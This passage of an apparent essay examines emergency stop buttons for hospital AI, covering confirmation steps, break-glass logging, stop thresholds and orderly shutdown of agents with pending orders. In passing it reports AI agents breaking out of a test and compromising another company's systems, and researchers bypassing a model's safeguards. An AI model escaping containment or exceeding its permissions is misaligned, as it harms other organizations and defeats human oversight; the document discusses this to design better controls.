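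The case for removing friction from a ward stop relies more on analogy. A nurse who must phone for approval is in much the same position as the Philadelphia residents and may also put off the call. The analogy is weaker for a confirmation box, since a button marked "Stop" doesn't suggest that stopping is prohibited. The New York results show that a box can prevent slips with a delay of seconds. But a mistaken ward stop is usually easy to reverse, which keeps *c* low, so a box would prevent little harm. It would be more useful for a hospital-wide stop, where a slip affects many more patients.

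The Therac-25's one-key restart shows why restarting should require extra steps. But when the AI is itself a safeguard, a slow restart can also endanger patients. If a hospital has stopped its AI allergy checks and the pharmacists can't review every order by hand, each hour of testing leaves patients at risk of getting drugs they're allergic to. The hospital should then test the checks faster, or restart them first on the wards least able to check orders by hand.

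Hospitals will sometimes make a step too easy or too hard to get past, and they can be slow to correct it. Staff told Khan and Schnipper that changing an alert could take months, partly because a committee might not meet for another month and might then refer the question to another group. The hospital had thousands of interruptive alerts and retired at most two a month. The Philadelphia researchers found the four delays because the ethics board required them to look for problems every month. A hospital that adds a confirmation step to its emergency stop should check just as regularly for stops that people began but did not finish.

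### A trial of the stop button

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by randomly assigning clinicians to one of three stop buttons in a simulated ward. The first would stop the AI at once, the second would open a confirmation box and the third would require a call to an on-call officer. Some simulations would contain a real fault, such as the change of laboratory units. Others would contain correct output that looks wrong, such as a surge of sepsis alerts during an outbreak. Without the simulations of correct output, the immediate button would look better than it is, because every stop would be justified.

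The researchers would record how many faults clinicians stopped, how many outputs got through before each stop, how often clinicians stopped a working AI and how many stops they left unfinished. A trial would need about 200 independent faults per design, or about 600 for three designs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if clinicians stopped 90% of faults with one design and 80% with another. If a typical hospital had one real fault a year, collecting that many on wards would take 600 hospitals a whole year, so the trial should begin with simulations.

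A trial of that size would probably also show whether people abandon the confirmation box. If clinicians left one stop in 50 unfinished, researchers would have a 98% chance of seeing this at least once in 200 faults. Simulations can't show how many real patients a needless stop would harm, so a second trial would have to randomize hospital wards. It should count missed treatment during needless stops and faulty output during delayed ones, and an independent board should review both every month.

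## Can the reasons be recorded afterwards?

After a stop, the hospital needs to know why somebody pressed the button. If a nurse has to enter the reason before the AI stops, she may be called away with the form unfinished and the AI still running, as can happen with a confirmation box, or she may not know what went wrong. In the lactate example, the nurse could see at 2:10 a.m. that three comfortable patients had sepsis alerts, but she could not have known that the laboratory had changed its units.

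Those who want clinicians to give a reason before stopping the system object that a reason left until later may never be recorded. A clinician who does record one later may know by then whether the stop was a mistake, and may write the account to protect themselves. Those who want the reason first also fear that if a stop needs no explanation, staff will routinely use it to silence alerts they find annoying. Hospitals have already had these problems with patient records and drug cabinets, both of which let staff bypass the usual controls in an emergency.

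### Break-glass access

Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets a clinician open a record that the system would normally withhold. An emergency doctor might use it when a patient arrives unconscious and the patient's medications are listed in psychiatric notes that the doctor has no permission to read.

1. The doctor tries to open the notes. The system warns her that she is outside her normal permissions and offers emergency access.
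2. She accepts, and the notes open at once, usually for a limited time. Nobody has to approve it.
3. The system logs her name, the patient, the time and the documents she reads.
4. It notifies a responsible person, for instance by email.
5. That person checks afterwards whether she had a good reason.

Røstad's *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that hospitals need such a route because care is too unpredictable for strict access rules and because, in a crisis, clinicians' access to information matters more than its privacy.

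The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic patient information in an emergency. According to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, it also requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding patient information. The rule doesn't require users to give a reason or set a deadline for examining the log. It covers only access to information, so it doesn't give anyone the power to stop an AI.

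Break-glass systems postpone the review, but many still require clinicians to enter a reason before the record opens. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals, lists this among the usual safeguards, along with retyping a password. Experience with break-glass access therefore shows what clinicians write when they have to explain themselves before they get access.

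### How clinicians use the exceptions

Norwegian hospitals allow two exceptions to the normal rules for access to patient records, one for ordinary work that the rules failed to foresee, such as treating a patient on another ward, and one for emergencies. Hystad reports figures that Røstad collected from eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the ordinary exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record look-ups, and emergency access 67 times. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) had already found that exceptions at one hospital were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

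Reviewers learned little from many of the recorded reasons. Hystad describes a project at Oslo's Rikshospitalet in which a third of the heaviest users of the ordinary exception did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 investigation by Norway's national auditor, found that the software at four hospital trusts accepted any word or single character as a reason. Staff told the auditors that the preset reasons did not fit their work.

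None of the four hospital trusts systematically checked its logs for improper look-ups on its own initiative. Oslo University Hospital had more than 100 million look-ups a year, and the University Hospital of North Norway made 45 log checks in three years. The trust in Bergen did, however, review its log of emergency access every month.

The difference in volume probably explains much of this. Reviewing each of the 54,096 ordinary exceptions for one minute would take about 900 hours a month. Reviewing each of the 67 emergency accesses for ten minutes would take about 11 hours. Hixny's *User Audits* describes a US health information exchange that reviews every emergency access request. A hospital could also review every AI stop if staff used them only in emergencies.

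Software can also narrow down a large log. In a pilot in Oslo that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and 29 went to managers for follow-up. The Norwegian hospitals may check their logs more carefully now than these older figures suggest. Hovind's *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* sets out new instructions that one trust approved in November 2025.

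A hospital in Porto, Portugal, had a similar experience with genetic reports, which Portuguese law restricts to a small group of specialists. In May 2009 the hospital gave everyone else a break-glass route, with a window that warned them about the law and required a reason. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues examined the log up to December 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*. Staff outside the group tried to open a report 5,608 times, compared with 567 times for the specialists, so the emergency route had become the main one.

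The window offered two preset reasons, urgency and membership of the authorized group, and a box for typing another. Urgency was the most common choice, at 40%. One of the three heaviest users chose it for 134 of 137 accesses. Another claimed to belong to the authorized group all 131 times, and the third typed the same sentence, about having ordered the test, 124 times. Some of these reasons may well have been true. If so, the hospital had defined its authorized group too narrowly. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether anybody was reviewing the reasons.

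Asking first therefore did not ensure useful reasons in either country, and it may have discouraged people. In Porto, users gave up after the warning in 2,537 of the 5,608 attempts (45%). Some were probably curious staff with no need to see the report, and others may have been clinicians who did need it, but the log does not show which were which. That may be acceptable for a privacy control, but if a warning on a stop button discouraged nearly half the nurses who tried to use it, many faults would continue.

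Even a log that runs in the background can discourage people from doing what they should. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the log would show it. In a separate survey of 264 health workers, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. An automatic record of every stop takes no time to make, but a nurse might still hesitate to use the stop if she expected trouble afterwards.

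### Drugs taken before a pharmacist's check

The closest precedent in medication is the automated dispensing cabinet, which is kept locked on the ward and releases drugs to nurses. Normally a pharmacist checks the order first. In an emergency, the nurse can use an override to take certain drugs for any patient without a written order or a pharmacist's review. A specialist quoted in Relias Media's *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk* calls this essential for emergency departments.

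Nurses also use the override when nothing is urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on automated dispensing cabinets, reports that many studies examined unnecessarily frequent overrides. Queues at the cabinet and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows may contribute. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organization, found that staff too often treat the override as a routine step, according to AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*. Hospitals also have no national standard for an acceptable override rate, according to *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* by Said, Joosub and colleagues.

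An override on December 26, 2017, contributed to a patient's death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The patient was due to have a scan, and at 2:47 p.m. the hospital's system received an order for Versed, a sedative, to ease her anxiety. The pharmacy verified the order at 2:49. ISMP writes that the nurse could not find Versed on the patient's profile in the cabinet, so she turned on the override, typed "VE" and selected vecuronium by mistake. Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cabinet recorded the drug's removal at 2:59. Tanios and Degnan, who assessed the hospital's corrective actions, attribute the patient's death to the mix-up.

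Anxiety before a scan is not normally an emergency, and the pharmacy had already approved the right sedative. The override let the nurse choose from drugs that nobody had approved for this patient. The danger of confusing drugs with similar names was also well known. Twelve years earlier, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) had described three mix-ups between diazepam, a sedative, and diltiazem, a heart drug.

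In the Vanderbilt case, the cabinet automatically logged the removal of vecuronium to the minute, but the patient's medical record contained no note that the nurse had given it. The log could not show why she had used the override.

The aftermath shows why people might write defensively. More than a year later, prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide. The hospital was also careful. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan*, written for federal regulators, opens by stating that it is not an admission that their findings are true. Such disclaimers are common. A nurse who has to explain a mistaken stop may be just as cautious unless the hospital limits how managers can use her explanation.

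Cabinet overrides are only partly comparable to stopping an AI. An override skips a check before a nurse gives a drug, and she can't undo giving it. Stopping an AI usually just withdraws its output, and the hospital can restart it. A nurse also needs to know what a drug is for before she takes it out, so it is reasonable to ask her then, but she can safely stop a sepsis alert without knowing what has gone wrong with it. Stopping an AI that checks for allergies is more like a cabinet override because it also removes a safeguard, so a hospital should review those stops sooner.

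### What the software can record by itself

The gateway that carries out the stop can save most of the record at the same moment, without anyone typing.

| What the gateway saves | In the lactate example |
|---|---|
| Time and person | 2:10 a.m., with the nurse's login |
| Scope | Sepsis alerts for 24 patients on the surgical ward |
| Model version and settings | The software's version number and alert threshold |
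| Inputs | The lactate results, with the units the laboratory sent |
| Output on screen | Three sepsis alerts |
| Queued actions | Unsigned orders for fluids and antibiotics, and unsent pages |
| Devices reached | 13 of 14, with the location of the disconnected tablet |

The gateway has to keep a copy of the inputs as the AI received them. In the example, IT corrects the units at 3:40 a.m. If a reviewer recalculated the scores the next day from the corrected data, all three would be normal, and the reviewer might conclude that the nurse had stopped a working system. The vendor might also have updated the model by then. The hospital should keep the record where neither the AI nor the person who pressed the button can change it.

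Some important information never reaches the gateway. Only the nurse can report that the three patients looked well, that she had told somebody to start fluids before she began to doubt the alerts, or that a colleague had complained about them. The form should include questions about these details but not about the cause of the fault, which the reviewer should determine.

### What a short reason can capture

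Choosing from a list of ready-made reasons is quicker than typing free text, and the answers are easier to count. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), a report for AHRQ, classifies the reasons that clinicians and patients give for rejecting software's advice. It draws on 30 articles and 150 reasons supplied by six organizations. Its six broad groups cover advice that doesn't apply to the patient, comes at a bad time, rests on doubtful evidence, could cause harm, conflicts with the patient's wishes or is impractical.

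In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) then turned the 28 categories within these groups into on-screen phrases, such as "Already performed" and "Not my role", that were meant to be specific, brief and unambiguous. They also recommended respectful wording, because patients may read it.

These phrases are most useful when many of them are reviewed together. If clinicians keep answering "Benefits outweigh risks" to an alert about high opioid doses after surgery, the hospital may decide to change the alert's threshold. A single reason is harder to use. Boxwala and colleagues had trouble interpreting some of the reasons they collected because the context was missing.

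None of the list's 28 categories covers software that has received the wrong data or is malfunctioning, which is also a problem for an emergency stop. The nurse in the lactate example could choose "Not indicated", which would be true of each patient but would look like an ordinary override. Some phrases have a blank, as in "Contraindication: ____", but developers are supposed to supply the options before anyone uses the software, so they would have to foresee the fault. The 2024 report mentions a separate classification of alert malfunctions, which may be a better starting point for a stop button.

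A hospital could offer four choices ("Doesn't fit the patient", "Wrong or missing data", "Too many alerts" and "Other") and space for two lines of text. The choices would help reviewers sort the stops. Reviewers shouldn't rely on the choice alone, given how people used the lists in Oslo and Porto.

### A record of the stop at 2:10 a.m.

The times in this table are illustrative.

| Time | What happens |
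|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | The nurse presses the ward button. The gateway stops the alerts and saves the automatic record. |
| 2:11 a.m. | The screen offers the four choices. She ignores them and goes to the patient who has fluid running. |
| 6:30 a.m. | The software reminds her that the reason is missing. |
| 7:00 a.m. | She writes two lines before her shift ends. |
| Within 72 hours | A reviewer compares her account with the automatic record and tells her the result. |

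Her two lines might read:

- "Three sepsis alerts in ten minutes. All three patients awake and comfortable."
- "One already had fluid running, so I went to check him."

By 7:00 she has probably heard about the laboratory's units, so the form has a field for what she saw before she pressed the button, and shows when she filled it in. She can add anything she learned afterwards on a separate line. If she corrects something, the software keeps the original entry.

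If the person who stopped the AI goes home without recording a reason, the charge nurse calls to ask for one and records it as secondhand. The stop stays in force meanwhile. The AI should never restart just because a form is missing, since the fault may still be there. The hospital also needs a register of stops still in force, so that staff can see a stop even if its form is late.

Seventy-two hours is long enough to cover most weekends, and the people involved should still remember what happened. The reviewer would find the laboratory's new units in the saved inputs and see that the software had misread them. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* suggests that such reviews can be consistent. Its researchers judged 300 overrides from patients' records and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is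 the agreement expected by chance. They did not know how often each clinician overrode alerts, which made it harder to judge anyone by reputation. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong if the record leaves out what the clinician saw.

### When later documentation is good enough

A hospital can check whether staff submit the forms. If 60 stops in a row have a reason recorded by the end of the shift, the hospital can be about 95% confident, using the rule of thumb described earlier for restarts, that staff omit the reason for fewer than one in 20 stops. Reviewers should also be able to tell from nearly every record what the clinician saw and whether the AI was at fault. If they often can't, the hospital should first improve the form and the automatic record, since the Norwegian and Portuguese hospitals got poor reasons even when they asked for them beforehand.

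The number of stops can also point to problems. If each of 25 wards stopped an AI once a month and each review took half an hour, reviews would take 12.5 hours a month. If every ward stopped one daily, reviews would take about 380 hours a month, and the hospital would have the same problem as the Norwegian hospitals. It should then find out which alerts staff are trying to silence and fix them. A sudden fall in stops after reviews begin could also be a bad sign, because staff may have become afraid to press the button.

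Researchers could test whether people change their accounts of events to defend themselves. They could film nurses stopping an AI in a simulated ward, then randomly assign them to write their reasons immediately or at the end of the shift. Before writing, half of each group would learn that the stop had been a mistake. If the late accounts matched the film about as well as the early ones, even among nurses who knew they had been wrong, hospitals would have little reason to ask for more at the bedside. If they didn't, hospitals could ask for a one-line reason as soon as the AI had stopped and the patients were safe.

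## Are patients safer once the AI is off?

The person deciding whether to stop the AI doesn't yet know if it is at fault, though a reviewer can usually work that out within a few days. Stopping a faulty AI spares patients its errors, but stopping a sound one takes away its benefits, such as catching an allergy or an early case of sepsis. Either way, the stop may leave tasks half done. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how likely a fault is and on what patients have to fall back on.

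### The stop threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is faulty, *H* the harm avoided by stopping a faulty AI, and *C* the harm caused by stopping a sound one. Both harms cover the period that the stop would last. Stopping is better on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

In the earlier example of a 600-bed hospital, turning off sepsis alerts that were working properly for 12 hours delayed one patient's treatment on average, so *C* is 1. Suppose that turning off a faulty system for the same 12 hours would spare four patients serious mistakes, so *H* is 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. A charge nurse who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a fault should stop the alerts, even though they are probably working. Two out of three such stops will be unnecessary, and if the hospital treats each one as an error, staff will learn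 to wait too long.

*C* and *H* both depend on the fallback. Suppose that in 12 hours one patient gets seriously delayed or wrong treatment with a working AI, six do with a faulty AI, and two do when nurses use a paper checklist instead. Then *C* is 2 − 1 = 1 and *H* is 6 − 2 = 4. A better fallback lowers *C* and raises *H* by the same amount, so their sum stays at 5 and the threshold falls.

| Fallback | Patients badly treated while the AI is off | C | H | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds |
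|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 4 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Paper checklist | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Checklist and extra nurses | 1.25 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5% |

A hospital with no fallback prepared has to be fairly sure of a fault before it stops the AI. If it has a checklist and extra nurses ready, it can act on a reasonable suspicion, so spending on the fallback also allows earlier stops.

If more than six patients would be badly treated with the AI off, the hospital should leave even a faulty AI running until someone can take over. This could happen with a device that controls blood pressure when nobody is free to run the infusion by hand. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a stopped system leaves patients at acceptable risk. For a sepsis alert, the safe state may be "off", provided the nurses have their checklist. For the blood-pressure device, it might be a steady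 infusion at the last safe rate with a nurse at the bedside.

The probability of a fault is hard to estimate. Suppose the sepsis software develops one serious fault a year, so the chance that one began today is about 0.3%. A single false alert hardly changes that, because working sepsis software produces many of them. If a false alert is twice as likely from a faulty system as from a sound one, the chance rises to about 0.5%, which is below every threshold in the table. Three alerts in ten minutes for comfortable patients on one ward are much stronger evidence of a fault. If they are 200 times as likely from a faulty system, the chance rises to about 35%, which is high enough to justify stopping the software if the paper checklist is ready, but not if no backup is prepared.

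A hospital can do this arithmetic beforehand, so that staff don't have to do it in the middle of the night, and give them the result as a plain instruction, such as "stop the alerts if three in ten minutes make no sense". According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, OpenAI has a similar rule for its own systems, pausing the activity behind its most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which suits a company whose experiments can wait. A hospital should adopt such a rule only for tools with a good fallback.

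The formula treats an AI as either faulty or sound, but many faults affect only some patients. It also counts a delayed antibiotic the same as an unnecessary one. A hospital could weight them differently, though clinicians would probably disagree about the weights.

### How well clinicians do without the tool

The fallback for many AI tools is a clinician doing the task alone, as before. Some evidence from colonoscopy suggests that clinicians may do this less well after working with AI for a while.

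During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate means fewer later cancers and deaths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced such a tool at the end of 2021.

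The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the tool arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance alone, but its size is uncertain. The fall was larger in centers that had started with higher rates, according to The Hospitalist, and the researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

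The study can't show that AI caused the fall. After the tool arrived, the centers randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, so doctors were not keeping AI for difficult patients. But the comparison between the periods before and after the tool arrived was not randomized. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a different mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the result. Its search found no other direct evidence on skills after exposure to medical AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

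Other studies give an idea of what patients lose when a working tool is off, but their results vary widely. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. The trial was only quasi-randomized, and the benefit was clear among experts but not among less experienced doctors. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covered 17,604 colonoscopies, the rates were much closer, at 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. Doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more worrying, about equally often either way (5.6% and 5.7%).

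If the Polish result is right, a hospital that measures its tool's benefit only at the start will underestimate *C* later. For example, if AI raises detection from 28.4% to 30.6% when it is new, a gain about as large as in the bigger study, switching it off on the first day would mean 22 fewer detections per 1,000 patients. If the doctors' own rate later falls to 22.4% while their rate with AI stays the same, switching it off would mean 82 fewer. The hospital would then need stronger evidence of a fault before stopping the tool, even though the tool was no better than before. The hospital could track the doctors' rate without AI by having them do some colonoscopies without it every month, which might also help them keep their skills.

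Most colonoscopy patients can wait, unlike patients with sepsis. A clinic that distrusts its AI tool could postpone that day's routine colonoscopies while it investigates, which is sometimes a better fallback than doing them without the tool.

A fallback can also fail along with the AI. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Dameff and colleagues used internet scans to look for hospital services that had stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services (22%) as directly involved in patient care.

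The scans covered only services visible from the internet, so they would have missed failures inside a hospital's own network. They also can't show whether the update caused each disruption or whether any patient came to harm. We can learn little from the outage about losing an AI tool alone, when nurses still have the patient record, the laboratory results and the phones. It is more useful for judging which fallbacks will survive a wider failure. Nurses can still open a sepsis checklist on the ward computer when the hospital stops the AI, but not when the computer has crashed, whereas a printed checklist works in both cases.

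### Shutting down in order

In a chemical plant, as in the refineries mentioned earlier, an abrupt stop can itself cause an accident. Perez explains that a running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and that cutting everything at once may release them. To shut down a reactor whose contents give off heat, operators might first stop the flow of raw material, keep the cooling and the stirrer running until the reaction dies down, then lower the pressure, and only then cut the power. Cutting the power first would stop the cooling while the reactor was still producing heat.

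US federal rules require plants to have written procedures for an emergency shutdown and to assign it to qualified operators. Even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, its order may not exclude the people needed to shut the plant down "in a safe and orderly manner".

Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A hospital's emergency stop also needs protection from attackers, because an intruder who could trigger it could switch off every allergy check in the building.

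The harm done by the shutdown itself belongs in the threshold. If it harms *T* patients on average, whether or not the AI was faulty, the rule becomes

p > (C + T) / (C + H)

With the paper checklist, *C* is 1 and *H* is 4. If a clumsy shutdown harms one patient every second time (*T* = 0.5), the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. For a sepsis alert, *T* is close to zero because the nurses only stop seeing the alert. *T* could be the largest term for an AI agent that is partway through changing patients' drugs.

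### An agent with orders in progress

Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. Gulf News makes the same point about payments. If an agent has told another system to pay somebody, stopping the agent may not stop the payment. The other system can still be carrying out the instruction when the dashboard shows no activity.

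In this hypothetical example, an agent renews antibiotic orders and adjusts the doses to patients' kidney function. After a software update it misreads the kidney results and sets some doses too high. A pharmacist notices at 5 p.m., an hour before the evening doses, and stops it. The shutdown then has four steps:

1. **Block new actions.** The gateway revokes the agent's permission to write orders or send messages. The pharmacy system and the patient record stay on, because staff need them for the other steps.
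2. **Hold the queue.** Orders that have not left the gateway stay there. Nobody deletes them, since many of the doses are correct.
3. **List what has taken effect.** The gateway's log shows which orders the agent sent. The pharmacy and drug-administration records show which orders arrived and which doses nurses have given.
4. **Hand over every item.** Each one goes to a named person with a time by which they must decide.

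At 5 p.m. the list might look like this:

| State of the order | Number | What the stop can do | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted and waiting for a signature | 10 | Withdraw the draft | The patient's doctor |
| In the queue | 8 | Hold it | The on-call doctor |
| Sent to the pharmacy, dose not given | 12 | Mark it as suspect on the drug chart | The ward pharmacist |
| Dose given | 4 | Nothing | The patient's nurse and doctor |

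The four patients who have had a dose come first, because they may need a blood test or closer monitoring. The held orders also carry a risk, because a patient may have no antibiotic if the agent had already canceled the old order, as in the earlier blood-thinner example. The on-call doctor should therefore work through the queue in order of when each patient's next dose is due, rather than when the agent wrote the order.

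The drafts can wait, but the other 24 items can't. At three minutes each, one person would need 72 minutes and would still be working when the evening doses were due. Two people would finish in 36 minutes. Before turning an agent on, a hospital can use this kind of estimate to cap the agent's unfinished orders at the number the staff on duty could take over in time.

Software companies often recommend quicker fixes, such as the quarantine and rollback that TechTarget describes. The quarantine suspends a queue without crashing the agent or the systems that depend on it, and the rollback can return a database to an earlier, safe state. The quarantine suits a hospital well, but the rollback is riskier, because returning the record to its 4 p.m. state would also erase everything nurses had written since, including the doses they gave. It is safer to correct the agent's orders one by one and leave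 the rest of the record alone.

### The British advice on pulling the plug

On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which AI had taken unsanctioned actions. In July, for instance, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test, and 700 of them then compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Perez recounts. The NCSC is still preparing the formal guidance that will replace its interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

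The NCSC says organizations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately, as quoted by Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Ending the agent's own process may not be enough, so the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its connection to the model it runs on.

The hospital should cut off the agent at once and then deal in sequence with the orders it left behind, so an immediate halt is compatible with an orderly shutdown. The exception is an agent halfway through a change that only it can finish or reverse, which needs the category 1 stop described earlier. A hospital can mostly avoid that problem by having the gateway send the cancellation and the new order together or not at all.

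Several of the NCSC's other recommendations would make the four steps easier:

- **A separate identity for each agent.** If the antibiotic agent shares a login with the pharmacy software, revoking the login stops both. With its own identity, the hospital can cut off the agent alone and search the records for everything it did.
- **Logs that nobody can alter.** The list of completed actions is only as good as the log behind it.
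- **Named people responsible for the agent.** They can be on the list for the handover before anything goes wrong.
- **Office hours first.** The NCSC suggests that organizations may want to run experiments when more staff are around to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. In a hospital, those staff would also be the ones to take over unfinished orders.

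The NCSC's advice is for organizations of every kind and covers how to contain the agent, so a hospital has to add what to do about its patients. It may also want to ask whether the agent should be running at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance published in May by agencies from several governments, says organizations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and adjusting antibiotic doses is neither.

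Many organizations probably can't do what the NCSC asks. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that in a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organization had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result, and the survey was not specific to hospitals.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

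Hospitals don't always decide when their AI is switched off. In June 2026 a government order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer, three days after releasing them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. |
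| June 12 | The US government orders it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disables both models for everyone. |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls. |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to both models. |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied only to foreign nationals but took effect immediately, and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic no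 specific details of its security concern.

Anthropic disputed that the risk justified the order. Its tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The two sides therefore disagreed about *H* in the threshold. The customers' *C* varied widely, from a student who lost a homework helper to a business that had started to rebuild its work around the model, but they all lost access at the same moment. Anthropic's account doesn't mention hospitals, and few could have built much on a public model in three days. An order against an older model could disrupt hospitals more, because they would have had longer to build on it.

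The restored Fable 5 was also slightly different because Anthropic had trained a new safety filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A hospital that had tested a tool with the original Fable 5 would need to retest the tool before restarting it, because some answers might now come from another model. Anthropic gave no firm date for restoring Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, promising only to do so as quickly as possible.

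### What a hospital needs when its supplier stops the AI

When someone outside the hospital stops the AI, the hospital loses most of the choices described above. It can't weigh the evidence, limit the stop to one ward or let the agent finish what it is doing, but it can prepare to work without the AI's answers.

A hospital first needs to know which of its tools would fail. ITPro recommends an inventory of the AI models in critical processes, with the providers, data and systems connected to each. A hospital's inventory has to include models inside other companies' products. A note-writing tool sold under its vendor's name may run on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the vendor may be free to change the model. Without an inventory, staff could see three seemingly unrelated tools fail at 6 p.m. on a Friday and spend the evening looking for a fault in the hospital's network.

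If the agent stops responding unexpectedly, the gateway should treat this as a stop, post the usual notice on every affected chart and hold the queue. The gateway also needs its own copy of the agent's unfinished work, because staff who take over may not be able to see a list of pending orders stored only on the supplier's servers.

The fallback also has to last longer. A paper checklist can get a ward through one night, but the June withdrawal lasted 19 days. Suppose an AI scribe saves five minutes on each of 400 visits a day. Without it, clinicians would need another 33 hours a day, or about 630 hours over 19 days. They can cover the extra work for one evening by staying late. For nearly three weeks, the hospital would have to see fewer patients, accept shorter notes or hire people to type.

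The obvious alternative is a model from a second supplier, and ITPro's experts recommend not depending on a single one. However, the second model will also make mistakes, and the hospital would be introducing it in a hurry. The hospital should test it on real cases beforehand and keep the results up to date. Otherwise it may replace a model that someone outside the hospital considered dangerous with one its own staff haven't checked. A legal article on Mondaq suggests older models as another option, since a government order is most likely to target the newest and most powerful ones.

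Contracts give hospitals little protection if a supplier suspends its AI service. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend the service if the law prohibits providing it, and exclude liability for the consequences. Running the model in a data center in the hospital's own country doesn't help either if the supplier can still shut it down remotely. A large hospital group might negotiate compensation for a suspension, but the money would arrive months too late to help the patients on the ward at the time. Any hospital can ask its vendors what they would do if their underlying model became unavailable.

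A future order might also stop the AI for only some of the staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If suppliers build such controls, an order could leave a tool working for one nurse but not for the foreign colleague who takes the next shift. The hospital would do better to stop the tool for everyone on that ward, so the whole team works from the same information.

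## Does a stop that is rarely used stay fast and visible?

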